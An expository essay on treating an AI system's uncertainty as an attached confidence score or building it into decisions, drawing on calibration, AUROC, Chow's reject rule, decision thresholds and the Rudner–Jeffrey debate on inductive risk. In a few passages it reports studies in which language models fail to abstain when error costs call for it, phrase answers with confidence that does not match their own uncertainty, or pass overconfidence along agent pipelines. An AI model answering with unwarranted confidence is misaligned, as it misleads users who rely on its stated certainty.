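# Whether an AI system's uncertainty can be an added confidence score or must be part of how it decides

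## Confidence scores, calibration and decisions

Many AI systems can produce a confidence score, a number for how likely their output is to be correct. Researchers call this uncertainty quantification. Image classifiers give a score for each possible label, and language models, the systems behind chatbots, will state one when asked. People disagree about how the score should be used. Some think it is enough to attach an accurate probability to every output and let whoever uses the output decide what to do with it. Others think a system is careful only if its uncertainty helps determine what it does, so adding accurate scores to a reckless system would not make it careful.

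Suppose someone asks a language model whether it is safe to take two medicines together, and the model answers yes, with 80% confidence. The system might only print the 80% beside the answer, which Rudner and Toner (2024) mention in *Key Concepts in AI Safety* as a way for a chatbot to show its limits. A separate program might instead block any medical answer with a score below, say, 95%. Or the model itself might use its doubt to decide whether to answer, look the drugs up, or say that it doesn't know.

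Uncertainty as metadata is a confidence score that accompanies an output but doesn't affect the process that produced it. Built-in uncertainty is part of how the system decides, so changing it changes what the system does. The two can be told apart by changing the score while holding everything else fixed. Suppose a system answers "yes" with 80% confidence, and the score is lowered to 30%. If the system only prints the score, it still answers "yes" with the new number next to it. If it uses the score in choosing what to do, it searches or refuses instead of answering.

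The blocking program lies between the two. The model is unchanged and writes the same "yes" at 30% confidence as at 96%, but the program withholds the 30% answer from the person asking. The uncertainty is therefore metadata if "the system" means the model alone, and part of how the system decides if it means the model plus the program. The system could also be defined to include the reader. Rudner and Toner point out that a doctor would order different tests for a patient with a 0.1% chance of retinal disease than for one with a 30% chance, even though a classifier would label neither eye diseased. A printed score can therefore change what happens, but only if someone reads it and has some idea of what to do about it.

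*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a blocking program of this kind. A model answers multiple-choice questions and states its confidence as a whole number out of 100. A second step corrects that number against past performance, and the system keeps only the answers that score at or above a cut-off. The designers decide the largest share of wrong answers they will tolerate among those kept, then choose the cut-off to meet that limit. Withholding the other answers lowers coverage, the share of questions that get an answer.

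There is also some evidence that models use their own confidence to decide whether to answer. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, was less likely to decline a question when its confidence was higher, across 1,000 trials with no specified confidence cut-off. Hard questions could produce the same correlation by separately lowering confidence and prompting refusals, so the correlation alone doesn't show that confidence affects the decision.

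Whether an AI needs to report a confidence score or use its uncertainty in deciding depends on who acts. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) separates three abilities: assessing one's uncertainty, reporting it, and adjusting decisions to it. An AI that advises a person needs the first two, while one that acts alone needs only the first and third.

### Beliefs, costs and rules

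In decision theory, probability means degree of belief, or how strongly a system or person expects something to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is. A decision rule determines which action to take, given these probabilities and utilities. The standard rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

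In the example of the two medicines, suppose a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one −10, and "I don't know" 0. At 80% confidence, the expected utility of answering is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the system should abstain. In a pub quiz, where a wrong answer loses only 1, the same confidence gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the system should answer. The decision changes because the loss from a wrong answer is smaller relative to the gain from a right one and the value of abstaining. The confidence at which acting and not acting have equal expected utility is called the decision threshold. It is about 91% for the medicines and 50% for the quiz, and a short formula gives it for any set of values.

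Abstention means declining to answer or act, including by passing the matter to a person. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) traces classifiers with a "reject option" back to 1970, and notes that a system can also act to reduce its uncertainty before it decides. That is often the better choice because checking can be quick. Looking up a drug interaction, for example, takes seconds.

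A language model's verbal confidence is the score it gives in words or figures when asked. Its internal confidence is the information about likely correctness in its output probabilities or activations (the numbers inside the network as it runs), whether or not that information appears in its answers. The two may not agree, and neither necessarily affects what the model does.

### Calibration and discrimination

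The arithmetic above only works if the system is well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is correct. In Rudner and Toner's example, eight out of ten retina images with an 80% score from a well-calibrated system show disease.

Calibration is a property of a batch of outputs, and a calibrated score can be no help in judging any single one. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster that assigns 0.6 to every answer from a source that is right 60% of the time. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, which is the ability of confidence to separate correct outputs from incorrect ones. The table compares this forecaster with two invented ones. All three score the same ten answers, six of which are correct.

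| Answer | Outcome | Constant | Sorter | Braggart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | correct | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 3 | correct | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 4 | correct | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| 5 | wrong | 60% | 80% | 85% |
| 6 | correct | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 7 | correct | 60% | 40% | 95% |
| 8 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
| 10 | wrong | 60% | 40% | 85% |
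| Expected calibration error | | 0 | 0 | 0.37 |
| AUROC | | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

Expected calibration error groups outputs by confidence, measures the gap between average confidence and the share correct in each group, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct answer has a higher score than a randomly drawn wrong one. Ties count as half a win, and an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

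If a program blocks answers that score below a cut-off, Constant's ten answers either all pass or are all blocked, wherever the cut-off is set. With Sorter, a cut-off of 70% passes five answers, one of them wrong, which halves the error rate but blocks two correct answers. With Braggart, the same cut-off passes everything, including the errors, but a cut-off of 90% passes exactly the six correct answers. Braggart's scores are badly wrong as probabilities, but anyone with a record of its past performance can correct them by relabelling. Relabelling wouldn't help the program filter Constant's answers, because they all have the same score.

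This may explain why researchers disagree about which property matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats ranking as less useful for deployment than calibration, while Yona and colleagues want evaluations to prioritize discrimination. A reader who sees only the printed score needs it to match how often such answers are correct, while an engineer who can move a cut-off needs the scores to rank correct answers above incorrect ones.

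Current confidence scores are only moderately good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Yona and colleagues find that published AUROC values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, with an AUROC of 0.71. Reducing its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers, and even at an AUROC of 0.85 the loss was about 28%. The simulated data match one published calibration curve, so the figures give a sense of scale and don't measure any particular product. The same trade-off applies to a model that decides for itself, if it has only the same signal, because building uncertainty into the decision doesn't make the signal more accurate. Yona and colleagues propose giving the answer and hedging it, which leaves the decision to the reader.

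### A tag on every item of data

Ayla Reed's *Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) gives a detailed version of the view that uncertainty can be added as a label. It proposes a standard under which every item of data in a digital system carries a tag with its quantified uncertainty. Reed was a US Air Force major managing programmes at a supercomputing centre in Hawaii, and the proposal is her own, not official policy.

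She wants the tags even where nobody has a use for them yet. For example, a device that reads fault codes from an F-16 would tag each reading, though the device contains no machine learning. Someone might later pool the readings from the whole fleet to forecast maintenance, and the forecasting model could then combine the tags to estimate the uncertainty of its own output.

This is attractive partly because the military has not settled what a machine may decide alone. If the tags are already in the data, the military can set the policy later and change it without rebuilding the sensors. Under Reed's scheme, the Department of Defense would sort actions into those a machine may never take by itself, those it may take sometimes or in part, and those it may always take. It would set minimum levels of certainty for each class or for particular actions, depending on how critical the actions are,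 and commanders could set such levels in advance for their own operations.

Reed's example comes from space surveillance, where a model matches infrared sensor data to known objects. If a match is more than 95% certain, the system updates the official catalogue automatically. If it is between 75% and 95% certain, the system may look for a match in signals intelligence that is also more than 75% certain, or send the case to a human to verify. She gives no rule for matches below 75%.

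Reed's design is sensible, but its confidence tags are no longer just metadata. A score of 0.96 changes a catalogue entry only because an if-then rule requires it. The rules reflect somebody's judgment that a one-in-twenty chance of a wrong entry is tolerable and that an 80% match is worth a person's time. Without them, the tags could stay in the database for years without affecting any action. Reed is therefore proposing the blocking program, with commanders writing the rule. The F-16 fault reader is a purer case of metadata, and so are matches below 75%, which are tagged even though it is unclear what the system does with them.

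The rule also depends on accurate tags. Rudner and Toner warn that an ordinary classifier's scores come from training for accurate outputs, so a score of 99.9% is not necessarily more reliable than one of 95%. They add that a model that is well calibrated in the laboratory can lose that calibration when the data change, as when a car trained on San Francisco roads drives in snow in Boston. Reed cautions that people misread even accurate probabilities, and that in very complex systems the combined uncertainty may approach 100% and become useless as a guide to action. She would still keep the tags because they show which inputs contribute most of the uncertainty.

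### What the opposing view can claim

In *Can machines be uncertain?* (2026), the philosopher Luis Rosa describes a neural network that is 85% confident that a claim is true, and a surrounding algorithm that treats anything the network rates above 80% as true. The whole system then reasons and plans as if it were certain. Rosa argues that such a system is not uncertain at all, because a stored probability counts as the system's uncertainty only if it does what uncertainty does, such as making the system hesitate over decisions that depend on whether the claim is true.

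The natural reply is that the system is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty, which would at least let us call it defective. Rosa answers that this reply needs a criterion for when a system inherits the uncertainty of its parts. If a system has one confident component and one uncertain one, and always follows the confident one, it would be odd to call the system uncertain.

This is largely a dispute over terminology, and the 85% is useful to an engineer repairing the system whatever it is called. But the example shows that an external rule can discard uncertainty as easily as use it, because 81% and 99% lead to the same behaviour above the cut-off. Reed's catalogue has the same kind of cut-off at 95%, although there the tag would stay on the entry for a later user to find.

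People who say that uncertainty must be built in can mean three different things. The most modest is that a score alone does not change behaviour. This is true almost by definition if the system only prints the score, but it is an empirical question if a model both states its confidence and chooses what to do, since the model might act on what it states. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' verbal confidence stayed level as the penalty for wrong answers rose, as it should, because the penalty does not change how likely an answer is to be right. Yet the models failed to abstain when the penalties called for it, and they would have earned significantly more utility by making the best use of their stated confidence.

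A stronger claim is that a score plus an external rule is not enough. The result just described counts against it, because that best policy is itself an external rule applied to a score. One argument for the claim is that a single number doesn't show what the system is unsure about. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) considers a robot that may be unsure which object an instruction refers to, or whether its last action worked. It should ask a question in the first case and look again in the second, but its score could be 70% in both. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) puts a separate governance policy between an AI's recommendation and the final action, and argues that the AI's reported confidence is not sufficient for governance. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* that a score given after the output is finished comes too late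 to help when the reasoning went wrong at an early step. These objections are fair, but a defender of external rules can ask for more scores, one for each step and each proposition. To establish the stronger claim, someone would have to show that a rule still fails when it has good scores for the relevant steps and propositions.

The most demanding claim is that uncertainty must be part of a system's architecture, meaning its components and what passes between them. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make this claim in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* about AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks in many steps. They argue that the missing piece is a way to preserve doubt when one component passes its decision to the next, "not another confidence score". In their experiment, giving the downstream model an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model they tested. This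 is good evidence for passing on some signal of uncertainty, but weaker evidence that the signal has to be richer than a number.

A fair test of whether uncertainty must be part of how a system decides would compare a system with built-in uncertainty against an ordinary one that has the same information and a well-chosen external rule. If the ordinary system does as well, the claim fails for that task. Building uncertainty in also carries a risk, because if a model is trained to act on internal confidence that is wrong, the mistake is hard to correct. An engineer can quickly change a bad cut-off in a separate program.

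## When a calibrated probability is enough

Decision theory gives good reason to expect that an ordinary system with a well-chosen external rule can match one with built-in uncertainty. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if they assigned a probability to every state of the world and a utility to every outcome, and always chose the action with the highest expected utility. The probabilities and utilities are separate inputs, so a weather service can forecast the chance of rain without knowing how much each listener minds getting wet.

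This split lets one prediction serve many decisions. In *Omnipredictors*, Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021) point out that a person's chance of having an infectious disease matters both to whether they should go for a stroll and to whether they should work in a nursing home, where a mistake could do far more harm. A new treatment may also be developed after the model is trained, with risks nobody could have allowed for in training. If the model supplies only a probability, a hospital can add those risks to its decision rule without changing the model.

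Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, makes the point formally. An agent that wants the highest average utility needs only the probabilities of the possible states, given what it has observed, and can discard the rest of the observation. An agent that wants a result it can count on 95% of the time needs a set of states that contains the true one at least that often, and should choose the action whose worst outcome within that set is best. The useful form of metadata therefore depends on what the user wants, but in both cases the module that supplies it can work without the user's utilities.

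### Deriving the threshold

Let a correct answer be worth 1, a wrong one −λ, and abstaining 0, so that λ (lambda) is the cost of error. If the system's confidence is p, the expected utility of answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × λ = p − λ(1 − p).

The system should answer when this is at least 0, the value of abstaining. Rearranging gives p(1 + λ) ≥ λ, so the system should answer when

p ≥ λ / (1 + λ).

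The pub quiz and the two medicines from the previous section are the cases λ = 1 and λ = 10 in the table.

| Cost of error (λ) | Decision threshold | Value of answering at 80% | Best action at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +0.6 | answer |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | either |
| 10 | 91% | −1.2 | abstain |
| 19 | 95% | −3.0 | abstain |
| 99 | 99% | −19.0 | abstain |

The formula can also show what a chosen threshold implies about the harm of errors. Reed's rule requires a match to be more than 95% certain before it changes the satellite catalogue. This makes sense if a wrong entry is about 19 times as bad as a correct one is good, and holding the match back counts as zero.

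The threshold also depends on what abstaining is worth. If it is worth a rather than zero, the threshold becomes (λ + a)/(1 + λ). Suppose a pharmacist will answer the question about medicines if the system abstains, which makes abstaining worth 0.5. The threshold then rises from 91% to 95%. If abstaining only annoys the person asking, and is worth −0.5, the threshold falls to 86%.

Engineers have long known this rule. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) credits C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 with bringing Bayesian decision theory into pattern recognition and deriving the best rule for rejecting a case. In the simplest version of Chow's rule, a correct label costs 0, an error costs 1, and a rejection costs c, so the classifier should reject a case when the chance that its best guess is wrong is greater than c. *Abstaining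 Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the cut-off for arbitrary costs to the ratio (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct label) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct label). If rejecting costs 0, a correct label costs −1, and an error costs λ, the largest tolerable chance of error is 1/(1 + λ), the same threshold as before.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example with c = 0.2, which corresponds to λ = 4. With two possible labels, the classifier predicts "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, predicts "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects anything in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same decision. If the costs are fixed, a system can learn which side of each cut-off a case falls on without estimating its probability. A probability is useful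 when the costs vary, or when whoever trains the model doesn't know them.

Chow also found that the slope of the curve trading errors against rejections equals the rejection threshold, as *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains. At an 80% cut-off, the last answers withheld are right four times out of five, so avoiding one more error means withholding four correct answers. At a 95% cut-off, it means withholding 19.

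### Why calibration matters

Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs poorly when the estimates contain significant errors. Calibration is a weaker requirement than knowing the true probability of each case, but treating a calibrated forecast as the true probability is still optimal among all rules that use only the forecast, whatever the utility function.

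To prove this, group the cases by forecast and take the group where the forecast is q. Because the forecaster is calibrated, the event happens in a fraction q of those cases. The average utility of any action across the group therefore equals the expected utility calculated from q, so the action with the highest expected utility also does best on average. A rule that uses only the forecast must treat all cases in the group alike, so it can't improve on taking that action every time. Choosing at random between actions gives an average of their utilities, which can't exceed the best of them. This holds for every group, so no such rule does better overall.

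Simeone gives a version of this proof and adds that the agent knows in advance how well it will do on average, because the utility it calculates equals the real one. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) proves the same result and stresses that the rule is optimal only on average across predictions. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* that the converse also holds, so forecasts are calibrated if and only if, in every decision task, people who act on them could not have done better by replacing every instance of one action with another.

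*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses an example in which carrying an umbrella on a dry day is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 3, so carrying one is the better choice whenever the chance of rain is above 25%. If the forecasts are suitably calibrated and the losses are the same every day, no other cut-off would have done better over the whole record. But this doesn't guarantee that no other sequence of choices would have done better. That would require every forecast to be 0% or 100% and right.

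The result also doesn't cover rules that use more than the forecast. A decision rule inside a language model might use information in the model's activations that the printed score leaves out, and it could then beat the best external rule. So unless the score contains all the model's information about its chance of being right, the proof doesn't settle whether an added score is enough.

In practice, nobody can check the guarantee exactly from a finite record. If every forecast is a slightly different number, such as 0.4137, each occurs only once, and in hindsight one can always find a better action for each. Bairaktari and colleagues show that even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can fail this test, however long the record is. Their solution is for decision makers to round the forecasts before acting on them, so that each rounded value occurs many times. This is a small change, and models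 that state their confidence as a whole number out of 100 more or less round already.

### Many answers and many users

A confidence score covers only the claim that the chosen answer is right. In *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) worked out exactly which decisions such a score is good enough for. They call a predictor decision-calibrated for a set of loss functions (a loss is a utility with the sign reversed) if anyone with one of those loss functions can use the predictions to calculate the average loss they will incur. They prove that, among the decision rules that are optimal for some loss function in the set, none gives a user a lower average loss than the rule that is optimal for the user's own loss function.

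They then show that ordinary calibration of the top answer's score is equivalent to decision calibration for one family of losses, in which a correct answer has a loss of 0, a wrong answer has a loss of 1, and "I don't know" has a loss between the two. This is Chow's problem again. If all errors are equally bad and the only choice is whether to answer, a single calibrated score is all the calibration the decision maker needs.

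Zhao and colleagues describe such tasks as a tiny subset of the interesting ones. Diagnosis, for example, can require more than a single confidence score. Suppose a model is 80% confident that a skin lesion is a harmless mole. The other 20% might be melanoma, or it might be another harmless growth. A doctor would treat the two cases differently, but the confidence score is the same in both. The doctor needs probabilities for all the possible conditions, and the amount of data needed to calibrate those fully can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

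Decision calibration avoids most of this data requirement by ignoring errors that wouldn't change anyone's decision. If users choose among a limited number of actions, the amount of data needed grows only polynomially. Zhao and colleagues tested their method on images of skin lesions in seven categories, using a classifier that was about 90% accurate. In their example of a hospital deciding whether to treat, the real loss was generally much greater than the loss predicted from the classifier's probabilities. After recalibration, the two almost matched. Across 500 randomly generated loss functions, however, the decisions improved only slightly, so the hospital mainly gains a more accurate estimate of its losses.

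With weaker forms of calibration, acting directly on the forecast may not be the best policy. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) finds that a cautious decision maker should in general act instead on the worst-case belief consistent with the available calibration guarantees. If the forecasts are decision-calibrated, acting on them directly is optimal again.

A model trained for specific error costs can do better than a general-purpose predictor with a decision rule added later. Gopalan and colleagues give an example in which the best linear classifier changes direction as the relative costs of false positives and false negatives change, and no simple adjustment turns one such classifier into another. Their solution is the omnipredictor, a single predictor trained without knowing the loss function. Once a loss is chosen, a simple transformation of each prediction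 does almost as well as the best model for that loss in a chosen reference class.

An omnipredictor needs more than calibration, which Gopalan and colleagues call a very weak property by itself. They use multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated both overall and within each of a rich collection of subgroups. They prove that this is enough for a broad range of convex losses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later theorem that requires only overall calibration and multiaccuracy, a weaker condition on subgroups, and also covers losses that aren't convex.

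I think this is the best theoretical evidence for keeping the costs in a separate module, because it compares that design with models built for the particular costs. But those models come from a chosen class, which may be much simpler than neural networks. The result also requires the predictor to meet the subgroup condition, which a chatbot's stated confidence of 80% is not guaranteed to do.

### When the score cannot tell right from wrong

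A calibrated score can also be too uninformative to support good decisions. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* tested eleven small models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the school science questions right, and a standard correction reduced its average calibration error to about 5 percentage points. Yet its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for finding the errors. The paper also proves that no correction that preserves the order of the scores can change the available trade-offs between coverage and errors.

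Yona and colleagues ran a simulation in which they drew 25,000 confidence scores for correct and incorrect answers from two overlapping distributions, then corrected the scores so that calibration was nearly perfect. Cutting errors from 25% to 5% still discarded 52% of the correct answers, solely because the scores did not separate correct answers from incorrect ones well enough. To bring that loss below 5%, the AUROC, which measures this separation, would have to rise from 0.71 to at least 0.95, far above anything they found reported for questions that depend on factual knowledge.

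The trade-off is even worse than it looks from these figures, because the 5% error rate is a share of all questions, including the unanswered ones. At that rate, the model answers 36% of the questions correctly and 5% incorrectly, so about one in eight of its answers is wrong. Based on the score distributions used, reducing errors to 5% of the answers given would mean discarding roughly 97% of the correct answers.

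The system would have to abstain on some questions even with a perfect confidence score. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the minimum share as (μ − α)/(1 − α), where μ is the share of questions the model gets wrong and α is the share of errors the user will tolerate among the answers given. For μ = 25% and α = 5%, the minimum is 21%, and with a perfect score every withheld answer would be wrong. Any abstention above 21% in the simulation comes from overlap between the scores of right and wrong answers.

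Chow's rule is still the optimal way to use a poor confidence score, but that may mean abstaining on nearly everything.

### Subgroups and new data

Calibration on average can hide serious errors. Suppose a model scores each of 100 answers at 80%, and 80 of them are right. Half the answers are to quiz questions, where λ = 1, and half are about medicines, where λ = 3. The thresholds are 50% and 75%, so the system gives all 100 answers. But 48 of the 50 quiz answers are right, and only 32 of the 50 medical ones. If 80% of the medical answers had been right, they would have earned 50 × (0.8 − 3 × 0.2) = 10. They actually earn 32 − 3 × 18 = −22.

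The scores were perfectly calibrated and the rule was correct, but the rule failed because the model was less reliable where errors were more harmful. The proof assumes that a given error is equally harmful in every case in a group. Zhao and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and they leave decisions that depend directly on the input for tools such as multicalibration. Checking calibration separately on medical questions would have revealed the problem. A designer who doesn't think to check that group, or has no labelled examples from it, won't discover the problem until the errors have done harm.

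Calibration also depends on the data used to check it. In the study of small models, the stated confidence of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B needed almost no correction on school science questions, but it had to be moved a long way towards 50% on questions built around common misconceptions. A cut-off chosen on the science questions would have let through far too many errors on the misconception questions.

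Kotte tested this kind of transfer with conformal risk control, which uses labelled examples to choose a cut-off that should keep errors below a target. The error rate exceeded the target on 14 of 16 transfers from one dataset to another. Adjusting the cut-off as results came in didn't fix this at any of the seven speeds Kotte tried. A monitor that received feedback on every case did better in one respect, because it did not certify any of the 16 transfers.

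With a few hundred labelled examples from the new setting, an engineer can recalibrate the score and choose a new cut-off without retraining the model.

### Hedging in place of abstaining

Yona and colleagues propose that models hedge their answers in wording that matches how sure they are, which they call faithful uncertainty. They measure how sure a model is by sampling several answers to the same question and counting how many contradict the one it gave. To measure how sure it sounds, they have another model estimate, from the wording alone, the probability that a reader would assign to the claim. The response is faithful if the two numbers agree. On their scale, 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means that the wording is unrelated to the confidence. Current leading models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

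Expressing uncertainty should be easier than eliminating errors, because the model only has to match its words to its own confidence. It also suits users who face different consequences from a wrong answer. A refusal applies the designer's weighting of errors, λ, to everyone, but if the model says "probably yes, but I'm not sure", a quiz player can write the answer down and a patient can check with a pharmacist.

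The weakness is that a model can be consistent and wrong. If it gives the same false answer every time, it is faithful when it states that answer confidently. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge will reduce them. A model that repeats an answer 80% of the time might be right only half the time, and using 80% in the threshold formula would then give the wrong decision. Yona and colleagues also redefine a hallucination as a confident error, which excludes hedged errors. A hedged error is just as dangerous to a patient who ignores the hedge, though the definition may still be sensible.

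An AI agent usually has no reader to interpret a hedge at each step. Yona and colleagues argue that uncertainty then becomes a "control layer", which governs when the agent searches and how far it trusts what it finds. Even an agent that can look everything up needs this, because it has to decide when a search is worthwhile and what to believe if a web page contradicts it. In their diagram, the control layer sits between the model and the harness, the surrounding software that runs searches and other tools. The harness uses the model's uncertainty to decide what happens next. A confidence score plus an external rule would fit this design, so the argument shows that agents need to act on uncertainty, but not that the rule must be inside the model.

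### Somebody has to apply the costs

All the results in favour of metadata assume a decision maker who knows how bad each kind of error is and takes that into account. For Zhao and colleagues this is the hospital, and for a printed score it is the reader. The assumption fails when a chatbot handles both quiz and medical questions but its blocking program has a single cut-off. A cut-off of 91% withholds quiz answers at 80% confidence that are worth +0.6 each, and a cut-off of 50% lets through medical answers at 80% confidence that are worth −1.2 each. Better calibration wouldn't help, since 80% is already the correct probability in both cases.

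The program needs a different λ for each question. Sometimes a person can supply it in advance, as Reed's commanders would for each class of action. In open-ended conversation, the question itself is often the only clue to how harmful a mistake would be, so whatever sets the threshold has to understand the question well enough to recognise what could go wrong. That could be a second model or the one that wrote the answer. If nothing in the system sets the threshold this way and no reader steps in, the system gives the medical answer with its calibrated 80% attached, and the expected loss is the same as it would be without the score.

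## Whether belief can be kept apart from the cost of error

Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether a scientist can judge how probable a hypothesis is without also judging how bad it would be to get it wrong. Decision theory suggests that scientists can, leaving whoever acts on the result to weigh the consequences of error. But scientists usually announce findings, and to do that they have to decide that the evidence is good enough.

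### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this decision always involves ethics. (He is not the Rudner of *Key Concepts in AI Safety*.) "Qua" means "in the role of", so the claim is about what scientists do as part of their job. The argument goes like this:

1. Scientists, as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
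2. No evidence ever makes a hypothesis certain.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad, ethically, a mistake would be.
5. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

Rudner compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. We would want much more confidence in the first before accepting it, because a mistake could kill someone. He also wonders how sure the Manhattan Project scientists needed to be that the first atomic bomb wouldn't set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

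The same choice comes up in statistics, where a researcher has to pick a significance level before testing a hypothesis. At the 5% level, a test rejects a true hypothesis about one time in twenty. A stricter level makes that error rarer, but with the same data it also makes the test more likely to miss a false hypothesis. The usual levels are conventions, and Rudner thinks the choice between them should depend on which mistake would be worse.

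Inductive risk is philosophers' term for the danger of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Rudner's argument challenges the value-free ideal. Elliott's *Characterizing the Value-Free Ideal* quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas's definition of that ideal, which says scientists should keep social and ethical values out of evaluating and accepting results as far as humanly possible. Defenders of the ideal can easily grant that values affect which problems scientists study, but Rudner's argument is harder to set aside because it concerns the step from evidence to conclusion.

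### Reporting the probability instead

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require value judgments, and concluded that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, but should say how probable they are and let other people decide what to do.

His main example is a batch of polio vaccine. Testers find no active virus in a sample, which makes it probable to some degree that the whole batch is safe. A physician is deciding whether to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet is deciding whether to give it to a pet monkey. The hypothesis and the evidence are the same in both cases, but a mistake would be much worse with the child.

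The threshold formula from the previous section shows the conflict. Suppose the harm of using a bad vaccine is 999 times the benefit of using a good one for the child, and 9 times the benefit for the monkey, with not using it counted as zero. The thresholds are then 99.9% and 90%. If the batch is 97% likely to be safe, the vet should use it and the physician shouldn't. A scientist who accepts the hypothesis for everybody therefore endangers the child, but always applying the strictest standard would deprive those with less at stake, like the monkey, of a vaccine worth having.

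Jeffrey says the scientist can either give the physician and the vet the same probability or make a separate decision about the vaccine for each of them. Separate decisions still involve value judgments, but those judgments concern a particular use. Even separate decisions are hopeless for a scientific law, because people will rely on the law in so many situations that there is no single answer to how bad an error would be. Quality control, the source of both of Rudner's examples, is unusual because everyone already knows what the product is for.

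Rudner had anticipated the suggestion that scientists should report only probabilities. He replied that a scientist who determines that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is p. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, so does reporting a probability.

Jeffrey answers that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities, just as they should not accept any others. This makes sense if having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. In another of his examples, someone is willing to bet at odds of up to four to one that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating. The odds show that the person is 80% confident about the ice, whether or not they have reached a conclusion about their own confidence.

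The answer is less convincing for a published probability. Somebody has to choose the data and method and decide that the number is good enough to release, and the cost of error should affect some of those choices. For example, if the vaccine is for children, the testers have good reason to test it for another month. But that doesn't make 97% the wrong probability on the evidence they already have. Rudner's rejoinder therefore shows that values affect how much work goes into an estimate, but he needed to show that they affect what the estimate should be.

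Jeffrey acknowledges weaknesses in his position. It needs a satisfactory theory of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis, which he didn't have, and he counts Rudner's rejoinder among the most serious obstacles to developing one. The position would also be hard to put into practice, and it looks nothing like ordinary science, in which textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws without adding how probable they are. He allows that these problems may defeat his position, but says that they wouldn't vindicate the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

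### Accepting without acting

The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected both positions in 1960. He thought scientists do accept hypotheses, and that denying this to escape Rudner's conclusion was like "crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". Audi (1982) explains in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* that Levi mainly objected to the step from accepting a hypothesis to acting on it. Someone can accept a hypothesis with no practical aim in mind, so the standard of evidence needn't depend on any particular cost of error and could come from general rules of scientific inference instead. Choosing to follow those rules may involve values, but a scientist who has chosen them needn't make a new value judgment about each hypothesis.

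Audi applies this to Rudner's drug example, separating the question of whether the hypothesis is scientifically acceptable from the question of whether to give the drug to the public. A scientist might accept that the drug isn't toxic, but plan more tests and refuse to support its general use in the meantime. The same scientist might take the drug in an emergency.

This shows that someone can accept a claim without acting on it, but it leaves acceptance with little use. A patient deciding whether to take the drug needs to know how likely it is to be toxic, and hearing that scientists accept it isn't toxic gives the patient less information than that probability would.

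Accepting every claim that reaches a fixed probability also leads to contradictions. Audi describes the lottery paradox, in which a person accepts anything that is at least 99.9% likely. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, this person accepts that each ticket will lose and also that one will win. The algorithm in Luis Rosa's example, which treats anything above 80% as true, would reach the same contradiction with only ten tickets. Each has a 90% chance of losing, so the algorithm would rule out all ten.

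### Coarse reports and hedged claims

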